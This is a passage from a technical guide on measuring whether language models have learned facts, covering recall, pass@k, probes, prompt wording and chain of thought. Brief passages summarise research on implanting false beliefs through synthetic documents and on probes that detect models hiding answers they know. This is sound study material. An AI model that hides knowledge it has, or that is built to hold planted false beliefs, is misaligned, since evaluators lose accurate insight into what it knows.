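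| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

The strongest models in the study, since overtaken by newer ones, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when answering without thinking. Most of their errors were therefore failures of recall. Small models mostly failed because they had not stored the facts. The smallest Gemma lacked most of them, so better questions could have done little to help it.

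Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% from the least visited pages and 84.6% from the most visited. The wording of the question made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. Both wordings in WikiProfile were ordinary questions, so the tests barely varied the form of the request and don't contradict the finding that small models could complete a sentence but not a list entry.

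In models with built-in thinking, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. For GPT-5 the share is 21.5 out of 33.7, or 64%. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by chance, let the model infer the fact from other facts, or help it retrieve what it has stored. More variety cannot be the main reason, because models with built-in thinking gave the right answer more consistently when they used it. Inference is harder to exclude, but thinking recovered at most about 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded, and none of the questions needed several steps. Retrieval is therefore the most likely explanation.

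The Gemma models, which have no built-in thinking and reasoned only when prompted, behaved differently. They were more likely to get at least one of eight answers right but less likely to get most of them right. This suggests that the benefit depends partly on training, although the Gemma models also differ from the others in size and in many other ways.

### From Wikipedia to a fine-tuned fact

WikiProfile measures facts from pre-training, so its percentages are a poor guide to facts taught by fine-tuning. Even an obscure Wikipedia fact may occur in several places and wordings, while fine-tuning documents are often much alike. The method carries over better, because a developer who fine-tuned a model has the exact documents, whereas Calderon and colleagues could only assume that the models had been trained on Wikipedia.

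For Drovania, the developer would take several training documents, cut each one just before the first mention of Pelsk and sample eight continuations of each. Synthetic documents tend to repeat their fact, so cutting at a later mention would leave the answer in the prompt. If the model passes on at least one document, it has learned the capital, and any failure on the plain question has another cause. If it fails on all of them, the training probably did not work.

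The format of the training data determines which tasks resemble training, and it also affects what a model learns. In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on 126 facts about events of 2024, such as the Olympic Games and the fall of the Assad regime, that were too recent for the models' pre-training. They presented the facts in four formats: as questions with answers, as sentences with a blank to fill in, as French sentences to translate into English, and as text to convert into JSON, a data format for computer programs. They then asked one direct question about each fact, which shared only names with the training question, and one "generic" question, which required the model to apply the fact in a broader context.

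After question-and-answer training, the models answered 45–61% of the direct questions and 21–30% of the generic ones. After translation training, they answered 12–22% of the direct questions and 9–19% of the generic ones. Most of the models had scored 5–10% before any training. Larger models also did better with the question format, and the largest, with 72 billion weights, reached 72% on direct questions.

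Jan and colleagues attribute the difference to comprehension, which they think is needed to answer a question but not to translate. A simpler explanation is that the French sentence already contains the fact, so a model can learn to produce the English version without storing anything. The same is true of text to be converted into JSON. A question or a blank leaves out the fact, so the model has to supply it. Jan and colleagues also describe their scores as knowledge retention, but a model that misses a direct question may still have encoded the fact. Generic questions are even weaker evidence that a fact is absent, since models missed many more of them after the same training.

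### Recognising the right answer

Models often recognise a new fact before they can state it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each of 150 invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. After each pass through the sentences, they asked the models to give the answer and, separately, to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. The models consistently recognised correct answers before they could produce them. At some points, they judged proposed answers well above chance but produced almost no correct answers themselves, even though they could reason before answering.

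The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, did not reveal this stage, because it could fall steadily while the gap between recognition and recall widened and then closed. A developer who stops training when the loss looks low may therefore end up with a model that recognises Pelsk but cannot name it. Further training can have a similar effect. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

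A model that accepts every proposed answer will accept all the correct ones, so Davidson and colleagues average its accuracy on correct and incorrect proposals. The incorrect proposals need to be hard to reject. For the capital of France, London is a better test than banana. With fine-tuned facts, the wrong options should also come from the training documents. Otherwise a model may choose the correct answer, Pelsk, only because no other name on the list appeared in its training documents.

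Repeating a multiple-choice question does not rule out luck. A model that hasn't learned the fact may still choose the same option every time, perhaps because it sounds most like a city, and sometimes that option will be right. Calderon and colleagues shuffle the options so that the right answer appears in each position equally often. This controls for a tendency to choose option A, but not for a tendency to choose certain names. A recognition score is therefore stronger evidence of learning when it covers a hundred facts than when it covers one.

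A model may reliably confirm an answer that later training has replaced. Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences with a new answer to each fact and continued training. When asked for the answer, the models gave the new one, but they still accepted the old one as correct when shown it. If a developer changed the Drovanian capital from Pelsk to another city in this way, the model might accept both.

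Multiple-choice questions can also hide the reversal curse, because a list of options lets a model use the fact in its original direction. Asked which of four bands has Bobby Paterson as its bassist, it can recall each band's bassist and pick the band that matches. Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions were harder than direct ones when models had to produce the answer (GPT-5 recalled 74% against 82.9%) but no harder when they could choose it from a list. They conclude that models store the connection in both directions and fail only to recall it. But the models could have used the original direction, and the facts, which came from Wikipedia, may also have appeared in both orders in the pre-training data. The result is therefore compatible with the fine-tuning experiments in which models that had learned a fact in one direction gave the right name no extra probability in the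 other.

### Probabilities and the first token

Someone with access to token probabilities can measure how close a model came to the right answer without waiting for it to appear. The probability of an answer a to a question q is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × P(a₃ | q, a₁, a₂) × …

The probability a model gives to a city's name is hard to interpret on its own, because any long or unusual name is improbable. It becomes informative when the evaluator compares it with the probability of other cities, or with the probability that a control model gives to the same city. *Knowing but Not Saying* found that the first token of the right answer stayed near the top of the model's ranking after medical training, even as the score for written answers fell. Open models provide these probabilities, but most commercial models do not.

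An evaluator who can write the beginning of the model's reply can also supply the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. Across 16 open models, it corrected between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers to English general-knowledge questions. They counted only answers of two or more tokens, since otherwise the cue would be the whole answer. A random first token made the models less accurate.

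Giving a model the start of the answer can help it guess a fact it never learned. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with P can guess Paris without knowing it. Sok and colleagues therefore also gave models a wrong start that fitted the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned about the same probability, such as the L of London. The models changed their answers about as often after the wrong start as after the right one, so a single corrected answer is weak evidence that the model knew the fact. But they continued the right start with more confidence in 60–67% of cases, where chance would give 50%, so the cue does draw on stored knowledge at least some of the time.

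### Repeated sampling and pass@k

A model that usually gives the wrong capital may give the right one now and then. Evaluators measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who had a model write many programs for each problem and tested whether any of them worked. If c of n answers are correct, the estimate is

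pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one.

Suppose the evaluator asks for the capital of Drovania 100 times and gets "Pelsk" twice. For a single answer,

pass@1 = 1 − 98/100 = 0.02

and for ten answers,

pass@10 = 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99) ≈ 0.19

An evaluation that draws one answer would almost certainly miss the fact, and one that draws ten would find it about one time in five. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰, which gives 0.18, is biased and on average too low.

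The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best for a single attempt and 0.8 worked best for a hundred attempts, because many attempts help only if they differ. An evaluator looking for a rare answer should therefore use a fairly high temperature and report it.

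A high pass@k shows that a model can reach the answer, but someone who already knows the answer has to pick it out. Programmers can run tests to find the program that works, but a user who receives ten different capitals has no similar way to find the right one. Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k. If the question asks for someone's birth month, a model that guesses at random has a 58% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. An invented name like Pelsk is very unlikely to come up by chance, so a single correct answer is good evidence, provided that the name isn't in the prompt and the control model doesn't produce it.

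### Answers that a model ranks first and never gives

Failing to find an answer in a large sample does not prove that the model lacks it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They drew 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer to the list if it had not come up. Then they scored every answer on the list in several ways and measured how well each method separated right from wrong:

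K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

If K is 1, every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

Some of the scores used only the model's output, such as the probability of the answer or the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. For comparison, Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe to estimate, from the model's hidden state after a question and an answer, whether the answer is right. They trained it on other questions, so it could not have learned the tested facts itself.

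One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The list of answers had two right and four wrong, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probability of the answer was higher for the right one in three pairs, the probability of "True" was higher in five, and the probe's score was higher in all eight. The model never gave the best answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples.

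On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions (7.2% by a stricter count), the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. No practical amount of repeated sampling would have found these answers. Gekhman and colleagues tested only small models, because labelling and scoring so many answers takes a lot of computation, and the facts they tested came from pre-training.

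A probe shows that information is present in the hidden states, but the model may not use it. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to false facts that they had implanted. After training on synthetic documents, the probe mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity. But it gave much the same result when the false fact was only in the prompt, and models given the fact that way usually dropped the claim when challenged. A good result on such a probe therefore does not prove that the fact is in the weights or that the model will stick to it.

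Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true ones that they had implanted in the same way. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Detection doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the falsehood, because the probe may have picked up traces of the synthetic documents' style, which included more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

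Probes are most useful when a model's answers are a poor guide to what it knows. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. The method shows a model a question with several candidate answers and reads from its hidden states which one it recognises. When a prompt or training made models hide answers they knew, recognition scores stayed between 0.85 and 0.93. When researchers had removed the knowledge, scores fell to the level of questions the model had never been able to answer. A plain question would have produced a wrong answer whether the knowledge was hidden or removed.

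## Rewording the question

If a model has encoded a fact but misses the plain question, the easiest remedy to try is rewording it. The most detailed comparison of prompts on one set of fine-tuned models is from 2023, when Berglund and colleagues tested whether models could act on descriptions of invented chatbots. Changing only the layout of the request more than doubled the score. Those models are long out of date, and later experiments support trying several wordings more strongly than they support any ranking of prompts.

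### Seven chatbots known only by description

The researchers fine-tuned models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". These were base models, which had been pre-trained but not taught to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The experiment had six other chatbots. Albatross gives wrong answers, Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, Kakapo picks out the name in a text, Narwhal judges whether a text is positive or negative, and Quokka answers everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest".

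The training data contained no examples of these seven chatbots performing their tasks. Each test prompt named a chatbot and gave it an input, such as a question about the weather, without mentioning the chatbot's task. The model passed if it replied as that chatbot would. Each chatbot had 100 test inputs, and the overall score is the average across the seven.

In their first attempt, Berglund and colleagues trained the largest GPT-3 model on 300 identical copies of each description. It scored at most 6%, compared with 2% without fine-tuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the automatic marking. The model scored lower after five passes through the data than after one.

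They then had ChatGPT write 300 different versions of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". With these paraphrases, the score rose to 17%. Replacing a tenth of the identical copies with paraphrases was enough to raise the score above the untrained model's. They also added 50 demonstrations of each of three other chatbots, to show the model that a chatbot's description matches its behaviour. Demonstrations without paraphrases didn't raise the score, but the two together raised it to 37% on the same test prompt.

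The models had learned the descriptions far better than these scores suggest. When the prompt asked for a chatbot's description instead of its behaviour, even the smallest GPT-3 came to recall it almost perfectly, in wordings that were not in the training data. Some of the failures to behave as described came from missing skills. A model that does not know Zimbabwe's calling code cannot act as Aardvark, however well it remembers the description. But missing skills cannot account for all of the failures, because the models did consistently better when the description was in the prompt.

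Combining two documents was even harder. The prompt replaced the chatbot's name with a label such as "Latent's AI assistant", and separate training documents stated that the company Latent had released Pangolin. The best score was 9%, from a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights.

### How much variety the training data needs

Paraphrases do not always help as much as they did in 2023. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, continued training OLMo-2 models on 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports too recent for the models to have seen. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the original texts got better at drawing inferences from them for about 20 exposures, then much worse because it overfitted to their exact wording. When training included nine paraphrases of each text, the model kept improving for about 40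 exposures.

The advantage shrank when the researchers used larger batches. A batch is the set of texts that the training algorithm processes before adjusting the weights. Larger batches contained more unrelated text, which also protected the model from overfitting. At a batch size of 256, paraphrases made little difference to inference and slightly harmed the recall of stated facts in two of the models. Berglund and colleagues had trained GPT-3 in batches of 8, with at least 300 exposures to the same sentence. Overfitting may therefore partly explain why repetition failed so badly there, though nobody has tested this directly.

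Rewriting the material as different kinds of text worked better than paraphrasing it. Lee and colleagues compared these approaches on multiple-choice questions at a batch size of 1,024. On questions that required an inference, the model scored 41.3% before training and 41.7% after training on the originals with paraphrases. It scored 49.2% when part of the training text consisted of textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer pages on the same content. Scores on stated facts also rose, from 37.5% with paraphrases alone to 40.3%. The gains were modest, but they occurred even though the new texts repeated the tested phrases less often than the originals did.

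In an online post, *some quick follow up experiments to taken out of context*, a researcher repeated the chatbot experiments with davinci-002, a later version of the largest GPT-3, and had GPT-4 rewrite the descriptions as reports, poems and other formats. The rewrites greatly improved results on calling codes and raised the score for replying in German from 0% to 20%. They did not help with several other tasks, and adding more of them had no further effect.

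Researchers have not agreed on how many versions of a fact to use. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), accuracy on questions about invented companies levelled off at around three paraphrases per fact. Researchers who plant facts in models today often use far more text. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used 200 to 300 short documents per invented entity in each language, and Sutradhar and Roger trained each of 25 models on 10,000 documents about a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger used more partly because they wanted models to stick to a false claim when challenged, which takes more than answering a question about it.

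Slocum and colleagues found that it mattered more for the training documents to state the fact directly and agree with one another than to be especially realistic. A developer who wants varied training data should therefore vary the kind of text and the form of the statement, but keep the fact plain in each document.

### Five layouts for the same request

Berglund and colleagues compared several prompts on models that had learned the descriptions from paraphrases and demonstrations. The table shows the share of correct replies for the two largest GPT-3 models. "CoT" (chain of thought) is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

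| Layout | What the prompt looks like | Largest GPT-3 | Next-largest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong CoT | Tells the model that it is Pangolin, responding to a user, and has it think before it speaks | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Simple v2 | "Pangolin is given the input", then the question, then "Pangolin:" | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Weak CoT | Quotes a user's question and asks "How would Pangolin respond to this?" | 0.34 | 0.19 |
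| Simple v1 | "Input:" and the question, then "Pangolin:" | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Python | A line of program code that prints Pangolin's reply | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Weak CoT with a worked example | The same, after an example of another chatbot at work | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Python with a worked example | The same, after an example of another chatbot at work | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The models in each column had the same training, so the prompt caused the differences within a column. An evaluator who chose the Python layout would have credited the largest model with less than half of what Strong CoT brought out.

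The layout in the first row may lead because the models had seen it in training, rather than because reasoning helps. The demonstrations of the three additional chatbots used that layout, including a thinking step such as "I am Oryx, so I must respond in French". Familiarity with the form also made a large difference in Jang and colleagues' experiments with capitals. The next-largest model did better with Simple v2, and overall Berglund and colleagues found no significant advantage for the two layouts that sometimes made models reason.

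The line between reasoning and answering directly was also less clear than the labels suggest. Berglund and colleagues read ten replies per chatbot for each of the other layouts and found no written reasoning, but *some quick follow up experiments to taken out of context* used a stricter standard. For example, a model given "Australia" might mention calling codes before giving the number, which amounts to a small piece of written reasoning. Counting only bare answers lowered the score from 34% to 17%.

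For both reasons, the comparison is weak evidence about reasoning in general and about newer models, many of which have been trained extensively to reason before they answer.

Careful design did not guarantee a good prompt either. Berglund and colleagues refined only one layout, Weak CoT, by trial and error, keeping the version that scored best on a set of test questions. It still came third with both models.

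### Why the best layout differs by task

Results varied widely among the seven chatbots, which the average doesn't show. With Simple v2, the largest GPT-3 always produced Quokka's fixed sentence and was right about 70% of the time on opposites and 60% on calling codes. It was right only about 10% of the time on names and on classifying texts as positive or negative. It never replied in German as Pangolin or gave the required wrong answers as Albatross.

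Someone who had tested only Pangolin, and only with this layout, would have concluded that the model could not use the description at all. Yet in the two-document experiment, Berglund and colleagues used Simple v1 to get GPT-3 models to reply in German to most inputs. The models in the two experiments had different training data, so their German scores are not strictly comparable. But within the two-document experiment, Simple v1 was the best layout for German and scored close to zero on the other tasks, where only Simple v2 and Weak CoT did any better.

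One possible reason is that a layout suggests what kind of text should follow. Simple v1 puts the input and the reply in quotation marks, like dialogue, so a full sentence in German fits there. "Pangolin is given the input" reads more like a technical specification, where a single word or number, such as an opposite or a calling code, would be natural. This is a guess, but it fits Jang and colleagues' finding that the last few words before the answer matter most.

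Ordinary facts are likely to show the same unevenness. A label followed by a colon may work well for the capital of Drovania, which is a single name, but badly for the reason the government moved there, which takes a sentence to explain. Evaluators who test several kinds of fact should therefore compare wordings separately for each kind.

### Worked examples in the prompt

A worked example is a request with its correct answer, placed before the real request. Prompts with a few of these are called few-shot prompts. Berglund and colleagues added a worked example as a hint that the model should act on the descriptions it had read, but the score for Weak CoT fell from 0.34 to 0.08. They report no cause. Base models readily continue a pattern, so the model may have copied the behaviour in the example, such as replying in French, even when the next chatbot was supposed to do something else.

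The follow-up experiments with davinci-002 had the opposite result. Their prompt showed other chatbots giving bare answers, such as Raccoon replying "Off" to "on", and *some quick follow up experiments to taken out of context* reports that it "worked very well". The score under the strict marking returned to roughly its level under the lenient marking. The researcher concluded that the model could probably do the task directly all along but did not know what format to use. Worked examples also recovered most of the trivia answers that a model seemed to lose after medical training, another problem that was largely one of format.

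These results are compatible if examples help mainly by showing what an answer should look like. We cannot tell from them whether this is true, because the experiments differed in model, layout and training data as well as in the examples.

Examples in the prompt can also cue a fact. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers describing Pangolin, Albatross and a new chatbot, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German and asked for its name. It called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin speaking German, so the model had to connect the German replies with Pangolin's description.

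The examples explain only part of the 84%, because GPT-4o already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time when the conversation contained no earlier replies. The method also failed for Albatross and Axolotl, and for all three chatbots with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Imran and colleagues suggest that Albatross and Axolotl might be harder names because they consist of more tokens, but note that this would not explain why the model was also worse at describing those chatbots' behaviour.

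Current models make good use of examples in at least some tasks. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to work out how a set of fruit names was connected, then give the name two steps along. GPT-6.1-Terra, told to answer without explanation, was right more than 80% of the time after 32 examples. The connections were in the prompt, so this is evidence that newer models can follow examples, but only indirect evidence that examples help them retrieve facts learned in fine-tuning.

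An evaluator should run each request both with and without examples. The examples should cover facts other than the one under test and have different answers, so that copying is easy to spot. For Drovania, they could be three other countries and their capitals. If the model learned those capitals in the same fine-tuning, the examples also show it which body of knowledge the question is about.

### What has changed since 2023

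Newer models recall single fine-tuned facts much more reliably than the GPT-3 generation did, but they still have trouble combining two of them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data gave each question and answer in 30 wordings, and the models then answered questions about single facts almost without error. They did no better than chance when asked directly where Russ's spouse was born, but they usually answered correctly when they could write out the steps.

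The researchers could measure the right city's probability in two models, and in both it was no higher than that of a randomly chosen city. Rewording the question is unlikely to help in such a case. But the models could combine the facts if both had appeared in the same training document, or if one came from pre-training. An evaluator who gets a wrong answer to such a question should ask about each fact separately before concluding that the model lacks either one.

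In a 2026 primer, also called *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans says the 2023 papers studied weaker models but are still useful for their experimental designs. He points to more recent work as a notable update on how well models combine facts internally. His example is a model that, without writing anything down first, names the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model learned both facts in pre-training, which is the easier case.

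Models newer than GPT-3 are also sensitive to wording, although the comparisons mostly test general knowledge. *PROOF* (2026) tested 18 models on the same multiple-choice questions in several neutral wordings, and the wording affected every model's score. An instruction to be concise lowered one Qwen model's score by 26.5 percentage points and raised a Granite model's by 14.8. Adding an instruction changes a prompt more than the rephrasing that made no difference on Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia questions.

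Rewording the prompt can also change how models rank. *MemToC* (2026) measured how often models stick to an answer they know when a software tool returns a wrong one. Across three wordings of the prompt, the same model's score varied by 7 to 15 points, and one Qwen model ranked first with one wording and last with another.

### Choosing a set of wordings

For a fact like the capital of Drovania, a reasonable set of prompts would include a plain question, an unfinished sentence, a label with a colon, a command and a question within a longer message. These differ in form, which matters more than swapping in synonyms. It also makes sense to combine open questions with multiple choice, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) did for planted facts, to test both recall and recognition.

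If the evaluator knows the layout of the training data, they should include a prompt in that layout but report its score separately, since success with it may not carry over to other wordings. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) extended the biography tests of Allen-Zhu and Li from the one wording used in training to five for each attribute.

Asking each question in five forms is common and a sensible starting point, but no experiment has shown that five is enough. A practical rule is to keep adding forms until new ones stop bringing out facts that the earlier ones missed. Davinci-002 scored between 32% and 50% depending on the prompt format, and the researcher who found this recommended using several formats within one evaluation. Adding the same variety of formats to the training data lowered the score from 40% to 32%. Jang and colleagues later found that training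 on several forms helped a great deal, so the drop may have been peculiar to that set-up.

What to do with the results depends on the purpose. The average of the five layouts without worked examples, for the largest GPT-3, is

(0.42 + 0.37 + 0.34 + 0.29 + 0.19) / 5 ≈ 0.32

and the best is 0.42. The average is the better estimate of what users will get when they ask in their own words. An auditor who wants to know whether the model can use the information at all should look at the best layout, or count every fact that at least one layout brings out.

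Picking the best of many prompts favours those that scored well by luck. The evaluator can correct for this by choosing the prompt using half of the facts and reporting its score on the other half. This is impossible with a single fact, so the evaluator has to rely more on the comparison with a control model.

A rewording must also not suggest an answer. A model that has never heard of Drovania may say yes to "Isn't the capital of Drovania Pelsk?", and a wrong suggestion can do as much damage by making a model miss an answer it knows. *PROOF* tested misleading wordings, including false hints and appeals to authority, and the worst of them made models fail on between 9% and 79% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Many of the models declined to answer or chose a wrong option other than the one suggested, which an evaluator could easily have mistaken for ignorance.

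## Letting the model reason before it answers

A well-worded question can still fail because it makes the model answer at once. An evaluator can instead have the model write out its reasoning before it answers. On the Wikipedia facts in WikiProfile, this brought out roughly half of the facts that models with built-in thinking had encoded but could not recall directly. Most research concerns facts like these, which models learn in pre-training. For facts learned in fine-tuning, the best results so far come from questions that combine two facts, and from models that had practised reasoning about what they had learned.

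### Ways to start the reasoning

A chain-of-thought initiator is an instruction, opening phrase, layout or setting that makes a model write out reasoning before it answers. The table applies four kinds to a question about the capital of Drovania.

| Kind | Example | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "What is the capital of Drovania? Think step by step." | Prompts |
| Opening phrase | The evaluator starts the model's reply with "Let me recall what I know about Drovania" | Control over the start of the reply |
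| Scratchpad layout | The prompt ends with a field for notes, to be followed by a field for the answer | Prompts |
| Built-in thinking mode | The evaluator turns on a setting, and the model reasons in a separate block before it replies | A model with such a mode |

An instruction to reason first is the simplest method, but a model may ignore it. Writing the start of the reply is harder to ignore, because the model continues from the text it is given, and a reply that starts with "Let me recall" is unlikely to continue with just a name. Not every commercial service allows this. A scratchpad is a separate part of the text for reasoning. Some prompts in the 2023 chatbot experiments included one, but the prompts that encouraged reasoning had no significant advantage overall.

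Developers train newer models to reason without being told how. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes the thinking mode of Qwen3, a family of open models. With the mode on, the model writes its reasoning between two markers and then replies. With the mode off, the software starts the reply with an empty pair of markers, and the model has learned to answer directly after them. Researchers like such models because they can test the same weights with and without reasoning. The model has the same knowledge in both tests, so any difference in score must come from how it uses that knowledge.

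### Several phrases that switch on the same mode

Several of the many possible variations on "think step by step" seem to do the same thing inside the model. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They gave each model 1,000 school maths problems, telling it once to answer directly and once to reason in steps. They compared the features at the first token of the reply, picked those that differed most, and boosted them one by one to see which changed the model's behaviour.

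In Llama 3.1 8B, boosting a single feature was enough to make the model reason. When told to answer directly, the model solved 24.5% of the test problems. With the same instruction and the feature boosted at the first token only, it solved 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it reached with a step-by-step prompt. In one example, the boost changed the most probable first token from an answer-like symbol to "Let". In the Qwen3 models, boosting a few features made the model reason even though the prompt contained the command that turns thinking off.

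The researchers then measured the Llama feature under other prompts. "Think carefully before answering", "Explain how you get the answer" and "Solve the problem carefully" all activated it, in some cases more strongly than the step-by-step prompt, but accuracy was about the same. The researchers also asked the model to restate the problem using words like "First", "Next" and "Therefore", without doing any actual reasoning. This prompt activated the feature less than a request for a direct answer did, so the feature does not simply respond to words associated with reasoning.

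Stronger activation did not go with better answers either. In a sample of 200 problems, the correlation between the feature's activation and a correct answer was −0.02 for step-by-step replies. Activation also correlated only weakly with the type of prompt (0.14), though this was statistically significant. The feature seems to switch on the reasoning without affecting its quality.

Step-by-step prompting lowered most models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 28.7% to 20.7%. A limit on reply length is at least as likely to explain the drop as the researchers' conclusion that these questions depend less on multi-step reasoning. Qwen3-4B's replies averaged 510 tokens and hardly varied in length, as if a limit of about 512 had cut them off. A DeepSeek reasoning model, whose replies averaged more than 3,500 tokens, improved from 34.3% to 42.9%.

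All of these tasks are maths, logic or science problems. The study is therefore a good guide to getting a model to start reasoning, but it gives no evidence that reasoning will bring out a fact learned in fine-tuning.

### Joining facts that the model learned separately

Reasoning is most clearly useful when a question depends on two facts. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. The models could say where Russ's spouse was born only if they wrote out the steps. Direct answers failed even though the models had practised on similar questions. The researchers had invented 693 sets of two spouses and a city, and for 450 of them the training data also included the combined question, answered both directly and in steps. They tested the models on the other 243, for which the models had learned only the separate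 facts.

When the researchers left the examples of written reasoning out of the training data, Llama 3 8B still recalled the individual facts but became much worse at reasoning through the test questions. A developer who fine-tunes a model on facts alone therefore cannot assume that prompting it to "think step by step" will be enough to make it combine them.

Balesni and colleagues also tried to make direct answers work by changing the model's internals. The model has to retrieve the name of Russ's spouse before it reaches the layers that store the spouse's birthplace. If facts sat in random layers, they would be in the right order about half the time. The researchers forced the right order by training the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into the layers above them, but the model still failed. They then rewarded it for representing the spouse's name in its hidden state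 about a third of the way through its layers. It learned to do so for the questions it trained on, but not for new ones.

Direct answers did work under some conditions:

| Where the model got the two facts | Direct answers to the combined question |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, in separate documents | At chance |
| Fine-tuning, in the same document | Above chance |
| The prompt | Above chance |
| One from fine-tuning, one from pre-training | About 20% correct |

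When both facts were in one training document, placing a few extra sentences about the couple between them lowered accuracy only slightly, but placing facts about ten other couples there brought it back down to chance.

For the last row, Llama 3 8B learned invented facts about people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. It already knew from pre-training that Martin Odersky created Scala. On average, it recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If it had always managed to combine them, it would have answered about

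0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 0.64

of the combined questions, roughly three times as many as it did. A direct question can thus miss most of what a model could work out, even in a case where direct answers are possible.

Models can also fail when both facts are in the prompt. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu pre-trained models with up to 8 billion weights, then gave them prompts containing three people's birth years and statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. When asked for that other person's birth year, the best models were right about half the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

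Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to produce the linking name, "Hay", as an answer and to retrieve facts when it reads "Hay", but that the hidden state that leads it to produce the name may not help it retrieve those facts. Once the model has written the name down, it can read it like any other text. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found something similar in models trained on an artificial corpus. Both a standard model and a looped model, which passes its text through the same layers more than once, answered almost none of the combined questions when the linking name had not appeared in such questions before. When they supplied the linking name to the second pass as a token, much as written reasoning would, two of three versions answered nearly all of the questions. That worked only when they trained the models on the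 answer alone. When they trained on every token, as is standard for language models, accuracy rose and then declined, although the models still recalled both facts.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also points to a mismatch between layers, and reports that a looped model combined facts reliably. The two studies differ on how much looping can achieve, but both trace the failure to the step between the two retrievals rather than to either fact. An evaluator who cannot change the model's design has to get around this failure by having the model write out its reasoning.

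### Extra computation

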